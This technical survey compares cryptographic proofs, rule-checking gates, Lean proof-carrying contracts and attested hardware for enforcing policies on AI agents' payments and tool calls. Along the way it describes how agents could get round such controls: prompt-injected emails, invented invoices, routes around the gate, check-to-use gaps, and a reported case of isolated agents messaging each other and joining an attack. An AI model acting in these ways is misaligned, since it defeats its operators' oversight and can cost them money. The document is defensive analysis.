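The most detailed measurements are in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*. In its test case, a trading agent has to show a risk agent that a client's order is at most $10 million without revealing the actual amount, $7.35 million. The paper's gateway uses Bulletproofs, which ran on one virtual core of an Intel Xeon server with a reported clock speed of 2.1 GHz. The times are medians from a single logged run.

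| What the proof covers | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| one 8-bit range | 1.9 ms | 0.42 ms | 480 bytes |
| one 32-bit range | 6.2 ms | 1.02 ms | 608 bytes |
| one 64-bit range | 11.5 ms | 1.78 ms | 672 bytes |
| sixteen 64-bit ranges in one proof | about 173 ms | 13.7 ms | 928 bytes |

The paper's abstract gives the times for a spending limit as 6.2 milliseconds to prove and 1.0 millisecond to check, but its detailed results show that these are for one 32-bit range. A spending limit needs two, one for the amount and one for the cap minus the amount. Two 32-bit ranges total 64 bits, so the 64-bit row gives a better estimate for a complete limit. That proof takes about 11.5 milliseconds to produce and 1.8 milliseconds to check, and its size is 672 bytes.

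Sixteen separate 64-bit proofs would take up 10,752 bytes and take 28.5 milliseconds to check. Combining them into one proof cuts the size by a factor of more than eleven and roughly halves the checking time. It barely reduces the proving time, which would be about 184 milliseconds for the separate proofs, because the prover still has to process every bit. The paper therefore recommends making combined proofs in the background.

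Speed and proof size depend heavily on the method and software. The same author also wrote a simpler prover in about 300 lines of Python, which proves each bit separately so that auditors can follow the code. Proving one 32-bit range takes 749 milliseconds, checking it takes 766, and the proof is 28.3 kilobytes. The complete test case, from looking up the policy to writing the log entry, took about 1.5 seconds with this version. For the Bulletproofs version, the paper estimates the total from the separate steps.

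The prototype in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* uses Groth16 and has 531 constraints. On a desktop with an AMD Ryzen 7 7700 processor, it took an average of 61.9 milliseconds to compute the witness, 351.9 to make the proof and 309.4 to check it. These times include starting Node.js for each run, which a permanently running gate would do only once. Groth16 checking took around 8 milliseconds in other measurements, so start-up probably accounts for most of the checking time here. The proof is 805 bytes instead of the usual 256, probably because the software writes the numbers as text.

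This prototype's relation is supposed to include a SHA-256 hash of the agent's plan. SHA-256 alone needs about 25,000 constraints, so the prototype's 531 constraints cannot include it, and the software presumably calculates the hash outside the proof. Without the hash in the circuit, nothing in the proof connects the plan that satisfied the policy to the hash that the gate receives. Adding it would make the circuit about 50 times larger.

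Adapala and Alugubelly report a median of 2.79 seconds for policy proofs in their Aegis Protocol, but they didn't generate any proofs. They simulated up to 1,000 agents and drew each proving time at random from a distribution. They had set the median of that distribution to about 2.79 seconds, based on published benchmarks, so the reported median only reproduces their assumption.

Their robustness test for this figure also has a problem. They say they changed the latencies by 20 per cent up and down, and the median moved only to 2.71 or 2.88 seconds. If every proof took 20 per cent longer, the median would rise to about 3.35 seconds, so they must have varied something else, such as the spread. They also report that none of 20,000 simulated interactions ended in a successful attack, but the simulated attackers had no real proof system to break.

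### Longer policies

None of these prototypes was tested on a policy with thousands of inputs, or on one that runs as an ordinary program in a zkVM. But the gateway's timings allow a rough estimate for a long invoice. Suppose an invoice has 1,024 lines and the policy limits the amount on each line. With two 32-bit ranges per line, the proof covers 65,536 bits, 64 times as many as the proof with sixteen ranges. Proving and checking times for Bulletproofs are proportional to the number of bits, so proving would take about 11 seconds and checking about 0.9 seconds on the same processor.

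The proof would still be only about 1.3 kilobytes, but the gate would also need a 32-byte commitment for each line. These commitments would total 32 kilobytes, eight times the size of the amounts themselves.

A single hash of the whole invoice would keep the statement short, but the prover would then have to show that the hash is correct. The 1,024 amounts take up 4,096 bytes, which SHA-256 processes in 64 blocks. At 25,000 constraints per block, the hash needs about 1.6 million constraints, compared with roughly 65,000 for all the spending limits. Poseidon would need fewer than 20,000, but the company and the payment service would both have to use it for invoices instead of whatever hash their other software already uses.

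A zkVM would also have to prove each processor instruction, though many zkVMs avoid much of this work for common hash functions by using special circuits. For a policy that mostly hashes data, those circuits probably matter more than the speed of the simulated processor.

### The break-even condition

Let P be the time needed to make a proof and V the time needed to check it. Let D be the time a verifier needs to check the action directly, by reading the witness and evaluating the predicate. If n verifiers all have to approve the action, direct checking takes nD in total. A certificate takes P once and V for each verifier, so it saves computation only if

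P + nV < nD

If D is greater than V, this is the same as

n > P / (D − V)

If D is less than V, a certificate never saves computation, however many verifiers there are.

For a single spending limit, D is tiny, because a processor compares two integers in about a nanosecond. A real gate also has to look up the right rule and the facts it depends on, but the Python gate in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) averaged only 3 microseconds per decision over 1,801 recorded tool calls. Checking a proof of one complete limit takes the gateway about 600 times as long.

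With a larger witness, checking a proof can be faster than checking directly. Suppose a verifier needs 10 nanoseconds to read and compare each line of an invoice. It could process 800,000 lines in the 8 milliseconds that a Groth16 check takes. With 8 million lines, the direct check time D is 80 milliseconds, so the proof saves each verifier 72 milliseconds. If the proof took ten minutes to make, the total time saved would match the proving time after about 8,300 verifiers had used it.

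If proving takes k times as long as checking directly, and V is small compared with D, the condition becomes n > k, where n is the number of verifiers. In the estimate for 1,024 lines, a direct check would take about 10 microseconds and the proof about 11 seconds, so k is around a million.

Blockchains are the main setting where n is large. Thousands of computers repeat every transaction without relying on the sender's honesty, and users pay for each step of the calculation. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* uses a blockchain for agents that buy services over the payment protocol x402. A program on the blockchain holds the agent's money and releases it to the provider only if a proof shows that the provider ran a specific computation. If each computer on the network had to repeat an AI model's calculation instead, the service would be far too expensive.

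If the company stores its proofs, an auditor can also check them years later, even if the company hasn't kept the private amounts. In the gateway's case, checking takes 1 to 2 milliseconds per log entry. Auditors rarely number in the thousands, though, so here too the benefit is mostly privacy.

The inequality gives every second of computation equal weight, which is not always right. If the agent's computer is idle and the gate is overloaded, the gate's operator may care only that V is less than D. A single action has to wait P + V with a certificate and D without one. The prover has to process the entire witness at least once, so on similar hardware P is at least D, and a certificate always delays a new action unless the agent can prepare it beforehand.

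This delay hardly matters for short policies because agents are slow. In the simulated airline bookings that Yu and her colleagues used, a conversation took about 20 seconds even without a gate. Proving and checking one limit adds about 13 milliseconds per action. The gateway paper allows between 10 and 50 milliseconds for a check before each tool call, which is enough time for one limit except at the low end of that range.

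### Paying for privacy

If the verifier is not allowed to see the witness, it cannot check directly, so the break-even condition no longer applies. The gateway's test case is an example. The size of a client's order is personal data, and European data protection law requires companies to process no more of it than they need. The risk agent only needs to know whether the order is within the cap.

Proofs should then be compared with other ways of keeping the data private. Of these, a trusted signer needs the least computation. In the gateway's design, the system that stores the order already has to attest to the committed amount. It could also compare the amount with the cap and sign the result, which takes well under a millisecond and needs no range proof. When the same company runs both agents, as in the test case, a trusted signer seems the better choice unless the policies change often.

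A proof is more useful when several departments or outside companies each apply their own limits. The source can sign one commitment without knowing any of the rules, and the agent proves compliance with each verifier's limits. A proof is necessary when there is no signer that both sides trust to apply the policy.

With either method, an observer can still see which policy an agent is proving compliance with, and when. A burst of proofs about the order cap shows that the desk is trading heavily, even though every amount is hidden.

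### Gates that evaluate the rule themselves

If the gate's operator is allowed to see all the data, an ordinary rule checker is hard to improve on. In NOMOS, a language model translates the written policy into rules in advance, and the gate then applies them without a model. The gate uses only stored facts taken from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent can't get a booking approved by claiming that the customer agreed to it.

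In the airline test, an unguarded agent broke the encoded rules in 66.3 per cent of the calls that changed something, such as a booking or a refund. With the gate, it broke them in 2.6 per cent. Yu and colleagues also tried a second language model as the checker, which read the whole conversation before each of these calls. The average conversation then took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3, and the number of tasks the agent completed did not differ significantly.

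A certificate for the same rules would allow and refuse the same calls, so it would not make the agent safer. In the banking test, attackers hid instructions in the text the agent read. The gate stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent sent money to someone the user had paid before. The policy permitted those payments, so an agent could have attached a valid proof to each one.

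Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, address possible errors in the gate's own code by writing both the policy and the program that evaluates it in Lean. They prove once, when they build the gate, that the program's decisions match a separate mathematical definition of what the policy means. That proof applies to every action the gate will check, so individual calls don't carry their own proofs. It does not establish that the facts the program receives are true.

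The policies contain 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. Some rules depend on earlier events. For example, an agent may have to read an order before changing it, or may be allowed to change it only once. In customer service tests with five models, agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls without LeanGuard and none with it. The share of tasks completed did not change significantly (72.7 per cent without LeanGuard and 70.9 per cent with it).

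In a separate test with deliberate attacks, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. The test's strict policy gave agents no permission to write data, so any task that required a change failed. Requiring a cryptographic certificate for this policy would have blocked the same tasks.

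A gate with access to the data can also explain a refusal. LeanGuard can tell the agent which rule its action broke, and agents corrected 48 refused actions with this feedback, compared with 34 when told only that the action was refused. Sankar and colleagues also built a search for small corrections that the policy provably allows. If 60 of an account's 100 units are spent and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search can suggest 40. In tests that only replayed recorded sessions, it found a correction for 88 of 252 suitable refusals, in a median of 2 milliseconds. A gate that receives only a zero-knowledge proof can detect that the proof failed but not why, so any explanation or correction has to come from the prover, which has access to the private data.

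### Sending an ordinary proof with each action

An ordinary gate can enforce only a policy that it can evaluate by itself. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* covers policies that are too difficult for the gate to evaluate, for example because a payment's final cost depends on fees that are not yet known. The agent attaches a Lean proof to each call, and a program called the Airlock checks the proof before executing the call.

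The procedure has four steps:

1. The parties sign a formal contract, together with descriptions of what each tool might do.
2. The agent proposes a call and supplies a proof.
3. The Airlock works out for itself what the proof has to show, from the contract, the tool descriptions and the information available to the agent. The contract must still hold after every outcome that those descriptions allow.
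4. The Airlock runs the call if the proof is correct. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract with a budget of 2,000 euros. The agent may book only hotels rated at least 7 and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no proof exists that the booking satisfies the contract, and when the agent requests a rating, it receives a 5. The agent then books a hotel rated 8 for 900 euros. Later, a malicious email leads the agent to try sending the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that call too.

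The proofs in this example are one-line instructions telling Lean to work out the answer automatically, so an ordinary gate could probably have made the same decisions. The method is more useful when a proof requires a clever argument. Some contract conditions are undecidable, meaning no program can settle every case, but an Airlock can still check a proof of a particular case. In the break-even condition, D is then the time needed to check a proof the agent has already found. The agent does the search, which may take much longer.

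The paper contains no timings. Its list of things still to be measured includes the time needed to find and check proofs, and how often a request expires before the agent finishes its proof. The method offers less privacy than a succinct certificate because the Airlock sees the contract, the records and the proof. The travel agency and the family do not have to reveal how their agents work, but both must trust the Airlock's software and hardware, its proof checker and the tool descriptions.

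If the Airlock were not allowed to see the proof, the agent could use it as the witness for a succinct certificate, as in the Pi Squared method. This would add the work of proving every step of the Lean proof in zero knowledge. It seems worthwhile only when the proof would reveal something valuable, such as the source code of a proprietary program.

### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that can run a program without letting the computer's owner read or change the program's data. It can also sign an attestation, a document that identifies the exact program that ran. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use an attestation to show that a developer's agent ran behind a published safety filter.

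The developer loads an open-source program containing the filter into the protected area, and the hardware records a hash of that program. The private agent, loaded afterwards, can communicate with the outside only through the filter. For each response, the hardware signs the program's hash together with a hash of the user's input and the response. The user checks the signature and compares the program's hash with one calculated from the public source code.

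Filtering and generating responses took 25 to 38 per cent longer on Amazon's Nitro system than on an ordinary server. Making an attestation took another 97.8 milliseconds, and checking one took 5.1 milliseconds. The protected version also needed a much larger server, which cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about 1 cent.

The time an attestation takes depends little on how complicated the policy is. A Bulletproofs proof is quicker to make for one spending limit, but proving time grows with each additional limit. At the gateway's speed, proving about nine limits takes as long as one attestation. This is a rough estimate because the two teams used different hardware. A company that wants to keep thousands of invoice items private could avoid almost all of the proving time by running its policy in a protected area and having the hardware sign the answer.

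But the payment service would have to trust Amazon, or whoever makes the hardware, to identify the program correctly and protect the signing key. A hardware flaw could let someone sign a false attestation for any policy. The security of a succinct proof doesn't depend on whose computer made it.

Attested hardware can also run checks that nobody knows how to write as a short predicate, such as asking a language model whether a response is harmful. But the attestation shows only that the check ran. One filter in the experiments, Llama Guard 3, caught 54 per cent of the unsafe examples. Jin and colleagues also warn that a dishonest developer can study the published filter and design an agent that gets past it. That agent's harmful responses would still receive valid attestations.

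### Proving the model's whole run

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a provider ran the language model it advertised and did not invent tool results. The proof covers every stage of the model's calculation, from looking up the input tokens (the pieces of text the model processes) to choosing the output. Additional proofs show that each tool result came from a particular website over an authenticated connection, or from a program running in a zkVM.

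A language model writes one token at a time, so earlier systems needed a separate proof for each token. zkAgent needs only one proof, made after the conversation is complete. In the usual design, the model's prediction for each token depends only on the tokens before it, so the prover can feed in the finished text and recalculate every prediction in one pass.

Proving a 512-token conversation with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took 0.40 seconds per token, or nearly three and a half minutes in total, and checking took 0.42 seconds. The previous best system needed well over an hour just for checking. Wang and colleagues also report 99.74 seconds to prove and 0.28 seconds to check a run of a coding assistant, but their abstract does not name the assistant's model. Modern agents typically run on models hundreds or thousands of times larger than GPT-2, so these times are little help in estimating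 how long proving would take for a current agent. For a model with 13 billion parameters, *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* cites about 15 minutes for a single proof.

A proof can still save the verifier time. If the alternative is rerunning a large model to check a provider's answer, D might be several seconds on expensive hardware, compared with 0.28 seconds to check the proof. A customer without the model's weights cannot rerun it at all. But a proof of the run does not show that a payment is within policy. For a gate that only has to check whether the items are within the limit, the small proof is more useful and tens of thousands of times faster.

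### Models trained to prove their answers

In all the cryptographic systems above, ordinary software makes the proof. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum suggested in 2024 that a model could learn to make the proof itself. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, they train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is right.

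Their test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. The model also supplies two whole numbers, −1 and 3, for which

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6

The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side of the equation, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model output 3, it could not produce a matching equation, because any sum of integer multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. If it output 12, the check would fail because 12 does not divide 30.

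The model has to give a correct and convincing answer only for most inputs of the kind it was trained on, but the verifier has to reject wrong answers with high probability on every input, whatever the model does. A badly trained model therefore fails to prove many correct answers but is still unlikely to get a wrong one accepted.

One training method shows the model examples of successful proofs, and another rewards it whenever the verifier accepts its proof. Either way, developers must train the model in advance, and each answer becomes somewhat longer. Both methods also need a verification procedure that suits the task. That procedure hides nothing from the verifier unless it is zero-knowledge.

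For the payment of 12, a trained model would be a poor substitute for ordinary proving software, because the software succeeds every time the items comply. Training a model is more promising when someone has to search for the proof, as with the harder conditions in a proof-carrying contract.

### Choosing between them

All of these methods depend on the policy being right. The table compares what else each one requires.

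| Method | What the checker does not see | Work for each action | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succinct certificate | the witness | about 13 ms for one limit, much more for long policies | the cryptography and the compiled policy |
| Rule-checking gate | nothing | about 3 microseconds in NOMOS | the gate and the facts it receives |
| Proof-carrying contract | how the agent reasons | finding and checking a Lean proof, not yet timed | the Airlock and the tool descriptions |
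| Attested guardrail | the agent's design | about 100 ms, plus 25 to 38% on the running time | the hardware maker or cloud provider, and the filter |
| Proof of the model's run | the model's weights, if the proof is zero-knowledge | minutes, even for a small model | the cryptography and the model's judgement |
| Self-proving model | nothing, in general | a longer answer and a quick check | the verification program |

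A company can also use different methods for different parts of one policy. For the payment of 12, the payment service can see the payee, the date and the total, so it can check the rules about those directly. Only the three item amounts are private. If the company makes a separate Pedersen commitment to each amount, the service can add the three commitments to get a commitment to the sum. The company then reveals the combined random value, which lets the service confirm that the sum is 12 without learning the individual amounts. The company still has to prove that each item is within the limit of 7. Amounts up to 7 fit in three bits, so the proof covers nine bits and should take a few milliseconds.

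## What stays unproved when the agent is a black box

The gate can check a certificate without any information about how the agent works. For the payment of 12, the relation covers the items, the total, the payee, the policy and the agent's key, but not the agent's model, prompt or intention, so the guarantee is the same for a careful agent, a hijacked one, or an employee who types the order by hand with the agent's key. A certificate doesn't show why the agent chose the payment, whether the invoice is real, what the payment service does with the order, or whether the agent has another way to spend the money.

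### What the gate can ignore

Testing an agent gives weaker evidence than a certificate. If the purchasing agent handles a thousand test invoices correctly, the company learns something about how it handles similar ones, but a model update or an unusual email could still change its behaviour. The certificate's guarantee doesn't depend on that behaviour, because soundness covers every prover with feasible computing power. Gabbay's proposal allows for agents that don't meet their specification, which he calls "Byzantine", a term from distributed systems.

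Randomness in the agent doesn't matter either. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same invoice may lead to a payment order on one run and a question to a manager on the next. This makes it harder to verify the agent by re-running it, but the gate only has to check the order it has received.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* proves a similar result for its own gate, the Airlock, which checks Lean proofs. The contract's constraints hold for every agent and every sequence of requests, given certain assumptions about the tools and the Airlock. The proof assumes nothing about the agent, so an operator can examine those assumptions once and rely on them for every agent it connects later.

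The guarantee only restricts what the agent does. A gate can refuse a payment of 22, but it can't make the agent pay the supplier on time, and an agent that does nothing never breaks a spending limit. The travel contract in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* deals with part of this problem. The Airlock holds the agency's fee of 300 euros until the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the agent doesn't prove both within 30 days, the family gets the fee back. The family may still have paid for hotel rooms it can't use, because the fee is separate from the travel budget.

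### Choices and motives

A certificate can cover a choice if the policy defines the right choice in terms of data. Suppose the company must buy from the cheapest supplier, and three suppliers offer prices of 12, 13 and 15. Somebody commits to the list of offers p₁, p₂ and p₃. The agent then proves that the payee's offer on that list is p and that

p₁ − p ≥ 0, p₂ − p ≥ 0, p₃ − p ≥ 0

These are three range checks, and for p = 12 the differences are 0, 1 and 3. If the agent had chosen the supplier at 13, the first difference would be −1 and no proof would exist. The payment service learns that the supplier was the cheapest on the list without seeing the other two prices.

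The result is reliable only if the list of offers is complete. An agent that collected the offers itself could leave out a supplier that charges 11. The company could have a separate purchasing system collect the offers and commit to them, but the agent might still decide which suppliers to invite.

The data don't show, however, whether the agent acted in the company's interest. If two suppliers both charge 12 and one of them pays the agent's developer a commission, either choice satisfies the predicate, and the witness is equally valid whatever the agent's reason. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* states explicitly that a commitment to a request is not evidence of the agent's intent.

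Adding the agent's written reasons to the witness would help little, since the agent can write any reasons at all. Even a proof of the model's whole run, like those Wang and colleagues produce, shows only which calculations led to the order. The gate would still need a test that separates good motives from bad ones.

The company can instead ask for a judgement about the result, but many judgements can't be written as equations. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* gives the example of whether a message is appropriate for a client. The paper's gateway can record a judging model's input and answer, but it can't prove that the answer was right.

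In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular model with a particular prompt, when they sign, and agree to treat its verdicts as the truth. The expert in the travel contract rates hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock records each rating, so when the agent asks again about the hotel that pays the agency a commission, it gets the same rating of 5. This prevents the agent from repeating the question until it gets a better answer, but it doesn't prevent the hotel from posting misleading photos.

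### Valid proofs about invented invoices

An agent can invent an invoice with items of 5, 4 and 3, commit to it, and prove that it complies with the policy. The proof is valid because the relation doesn't constrain where the committed numbers came from. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* considers this a more serious limitation of cryptographic policy enforcement than proving time.

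One remedy is for the supplier to sign the invoice and for the relation to check the signature. The witness then also contains the signature σ, the statement contains the supplier's public key, and the relation requires

Verify(supplier's key, hash(invoice), σ) = 1

along with the limits and the sum. An agent that can't forge the signature can't invent the invoice, and the payment service still doesn't see the items.

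*libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving possession of one ECDSA signature, a widely used type, took 16.7 milliseconds on a Mac with an M4 processor, and checking the proof took 10.3. That test kept only the signature secret. To hide the invoice as well, the prover would have to prove that it calculated the hash correctly. The method is meant for identity documents such as proofs of age, and it requires no change to how issuers sign them. A signature designed to resist quantum computers took 858 milliseconds to prove, about 50 times as long as the ECDSA signature.

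The payment service still has to know which key belongs to the supplier and trust that nobody has stolen it. A supplier that colludes with the agent can sign an invoice for goods it never delivered. The agent could also submit a genuine invoice twice with different nonces, so the policy needs a record of invoices the company has already paid.

Many business records carry no signature. For these, *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* recommends running the prover next to the system that stores the data. The prover reads the amount from that system, and the system signs the commitment, so the agent never handles the amount. In a second version, the agent receives the amount with a signature that ties the amount to the commitment, so the agent can see it but can't replace it.

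In both versions, the gate has to trust whoever runs the source system. If the source is the company's own accounting system, the payment service is protected from a hijacked agent but not from a dishonest company.

An outside website will often do neither of these things for a gate. An ordinary encrypted connection doesn't help, because in TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, the browser and the site share the session's keys. An agent that saved a copy of the session could therefore have written the site's replies itself. Web proofs, also called zkTLS, address this by adding a notary. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes the procedure:

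1. The agent's software and the notary open the connection to the site together, in such a way that neither can complete it alone.
2. Only the agent's software sees the decrypted data.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript.
4. The agent's software reveals selected parts of the transcript, and the gate checks them against the notary's signature and the site's public key.

The gate has to trust the notary, because a notary working with the agent could help it forge a transcript. *TrustedARI* (2026) also describes a "proxy" version, in which an intermediary relays the encrypted traffic and checks it against a policy without reading it. The paper is about routers that pass agents' requests to outside services, and it argues that notary methods suit these routers badly, partly because proofs about large parts of a transcript would take too much computation.

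A web proof shows that a site sent certain data, but the data may still be false. If the invoice is on a page the agent can edit, such as a shared order form, the agent can type in 5, 4 and 3, download the page and get a valid web proof of it.

### Binding an attestation to a proof

Attested hardware can show the gate which program read the data inside the protected area, or enclave. Sending the attestation alongside a proof is not enough, because an agent could combine a genuine attestation with a proof about an invented amount. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* prevents this by tying each to the other. The gate issues a nonce, and the procedure then continues as follows:

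1. The program in the enclave reads the amount from the source and computes a commitment C.
2. The hardware signs an attestation that contains SHA-384(C, predicate, version, nonce, action).
3. The prover includes a hash of the attestation in the Fiat–Shamir calculation, so the random numbers in the proof depend on it.
4. The gate checks the hardware's signature, the identity of the program and the nonce. It recomputes the hash from step 2, checks the proof and logs a hash of the attestation.

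The hash in step 2 stops the agent from using the attestation with a different commitment, and the hash in step 3 stops it from using the proof with a different attestation. Both depend on the same nonce; otherwise, an attacker could combine a fresh attestation with an old proof. The governance team signs the list of approved programs, just as it signs the predicates, so a compromised agent can't get its own prover approved.

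If the gate refuses every proof that lacks an attestation, the first link seems to give most of the protection, although the paper argues that both links are necessary. The first link fixes C, and the agent can't open C to two different amounts. The second link mainly ensures that nobody can later separate a proof from its attestation, for example in an audit.

The author implemented this procedure but tested it only with a mock authority in place of the hardware, and anyone can work out the mock's signing key. The tests show that the gate performs its checks in order and rejects documents that don't match, but not that it is secure against a real attacker. In an early version, every proof failed whenever the registry had no entry for an approved program, because the prover always bound its proof to an attestation while the gate checked for a proof without one. Real hardware would add several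 kilobytes to a 608-byte proof, and each new build of the prover would need a new registry entry.

An attestation identifies the program but not its input data. Enclaves on Amazon's Nitro system have no disk and no network connection, so all their data passes through the host computer, which could supply a fake invoice. The program therefore has to open an encrypted connection to the source from inside the enclave, and the information it uses to recognise the source must be part of the attested program. Any password for the source must go only to an enclave that has passed attestation. The host could then delay or block the data but not change it. The paper specifies this arrangement, but its author has not yet built it.

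### From approval to execution

Even when the inputs are true, the proof covers only the order that the gate approved, and the payment that follows may differ from it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández call the authorised request q_auth and the executed one q_exec, and point out that a valid proof does not imply q_exec = q_auth. A better circuit would not fix this, because the prover finishes before the action happens.

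It is safest for the gate to carry out the order itself, using the same bytes it hashed. *ZeroGate* (2026) requires the final bytes and the caller's verified identity to stay fixed until the order goes out. If the gate only returns "approved" and leaves the payment to the agent, the agent can pay someone else.

When another company carries out the order, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest attested hardware or verifiable receipts as evidence of what ran. A receipt arrives after the payment, so it can help recover money but can't prevent the mistake.

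The same bytes can also have a different effect later. An order to "pay the account on file for this supplier" sends the 12 to a stranger if somebody changes that account after the gate's check. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, a program checks a file by name, an attacker replaces the file, and the program then opens the replacement. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that operating systems avoid this by keeping a reference to the file they checked instead of looking up its name again. Similarly, the payment order should contain the account number.

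Prices, balances and approvals can change in the same interval. Jiang and her colleagues tested ten open-source agents that operate websites through a browser and found the problem was widespread. An agent may spend several seconds deciding what to do after it reads a page. If it decides to buy something because the price is below its limit, the price may rise before it clicks, while the "confirm" button stays in the same place. Their defence monitors the page while the agent is deciding and checks for changes immediately before the click. This shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a hundred milliseconds but can't close it, because an agent has no standard way to freeze a live web page.

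Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the problem on 66 tasks for agents with tools. They rewrote the prompt, monitored data for changes, and fused tools so that less can happen between a check and the action. Together, these defences reduced the share of runs with such a vulnerability only from 12 to 8 per cent. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists just two papers on this problem.

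Certificates can make the gap longer because proving takes time. If a proof about a very long invoice took ten minutes, the facts behind it would be at least ten minutes old when the gate checked it. The context hash in the statement only fixes the context as it was when the agent made the proof, so the gate should recompute the hash from its own records just before it pays, and refuse to pay if the two hashes differ.

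For facts that the gate doesn't store, the order can include a condition, such as "charge at most 12". The payment provider enforces this condition when the charge arrives, as with the limit on a single-use virtual card.

### Routes around the gate

A certificate requirement affects only the actions that have to pass through the gate. The purchasing agent could avoid it by using a company card number from its mailbox or by persuading an employee to pay an invoice by hand. If the policy covers payments but not emails, the agent could also commit the company to a purchase by email.

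Complete mediation is security engineers' term for the requirement that every action pass the check. *ZeroGate* lists less obvious routes the check must cover, including retries, other credentials, direct calls to a service and background programs. It recommends trying to reach the service directly with the agent's real credentials, and switching the gate off to see whether anything still gets through. Some operators start with a gate that only logs what it would have refused. This can reveal routes they missed, but it doesn't block them.

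A proof about the gate can't establish complete mediation, so the operator has to arrange it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes three ways. The weakest is to place the gate at the single point where the agent's software calls its tools. The second adds a scan of the source code for calls that bypass the gate, but the scan misses calls that a program constructs at runtime, so it mainly catches accidents. The strongest is a rule in the operating system's kernel that blocks every network connection from the tool process except the one to the gate.

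Claims of full coverage need checking too. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate in an operating system's kernel for agents' tool calls. Its author originally claimed the gate covered all 123 paths from agents to the system. An automated count later found 59 paths, of which the gate covered 43, and the author withdrew the claim.

Such a count includes only the paths that somebody thought to look for. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through a software package store in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

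It is safer to keep the means of acting away from the agent. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the Airlock holds the money and the passport, and the agent never receives the passport's contents and can reach the outside only through the contract's tools. For the payment of 12, the payment service could accept only orders signed with a key that the gate holds. The company would still have to trust that the agent can't steal that key or break out of its isolation, which a certificate for a payment can't prove.

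## How a certificate for a false claim could be accepted

A payment with items of 9, 2 and 1 breaks the purchasing policy, so no prover should be able to make a certificate for it. But a mistake in the compiled equations, the gate's checking program or the cryptographic assumptions could let a prover make one. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collected 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use SNARKs, 124 of which could let a false proof pass.

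| Where the fault was | Vulnerabilities | Could let a false proof pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equations (circuits) | 99 | 94 |
| Proof system, including the verifier | 23 | 17 |
| Software around the proof system | 13 | 11 |
| Compiler | 6 | 2 |

Audit reports supplied 101 of the 141 flaws, so the counts partly reflect companies' choices about which code to pay auditors to read. Many of the flaws had no published exploit, and the survey found no publicly disclosed criminal attack. By 2026, some had been disclosed. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that took about $2.1 million from Aztec Connect, a privacy service on Ethereum.

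### Missing equations

Of the 99 faulty circuits, 95 were under-constrained, meaning their equations allowed more than the developers intended. A single missing equation can be enough for a false claim to be accepted. In the example payment of 12, the equation b(b − 1) = 0 forces each binary digit to be 0 or 1. If the compiler left it out for the top digit of the first item, a prover could set that digit to 2 and write 9 as 1 + 2 × 0 + 4 × 2. The items 9, 2 and 1 would then satisfy all the remaining equations.

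Ordinary tests would not reveal this mistake. The company's own proving software calculates the digits correctly, so it still makes a proof for 5, 4 and 3 and fails on 9, which doesn't fit in three binary digits. A proof of a false claim is accepted only if somebody has altered the prover to use a "digit" of 2.

*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in OpenVM, a zkVM. OpenVM splits certain 12-bit numbers into two parts. The upper part should be at most 15, but the equations allow values up to 255, so a prover could replace 4,095 with 8,191 in the middle of a calculation.

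In 34 of the 99 circuits, developers had translated the program's logic into equations incorrectly. In another 25, they had left out limits on the inputs, sometimes because they expected another part of the system to check the inputs. In 14, the program calculated a value correctly, but no equation forced the prover to use it.

Zcash, which *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* cites as evidence that the cryptography works at scale, had a missing constraint in its Orchard pool, where users hold and transfer coins privately. The flaw was present from the pool's launch in May 2022, and developers completed the fix on 2 June 2026. According to Wilcox, McGee and Hornby in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, a prover could put false inputs into an elliptic-curve multiplication and still pass the check. This would have allowed unlimited counterfeit coins, and Hornby confirmed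 it with a working exploit on a local test network.

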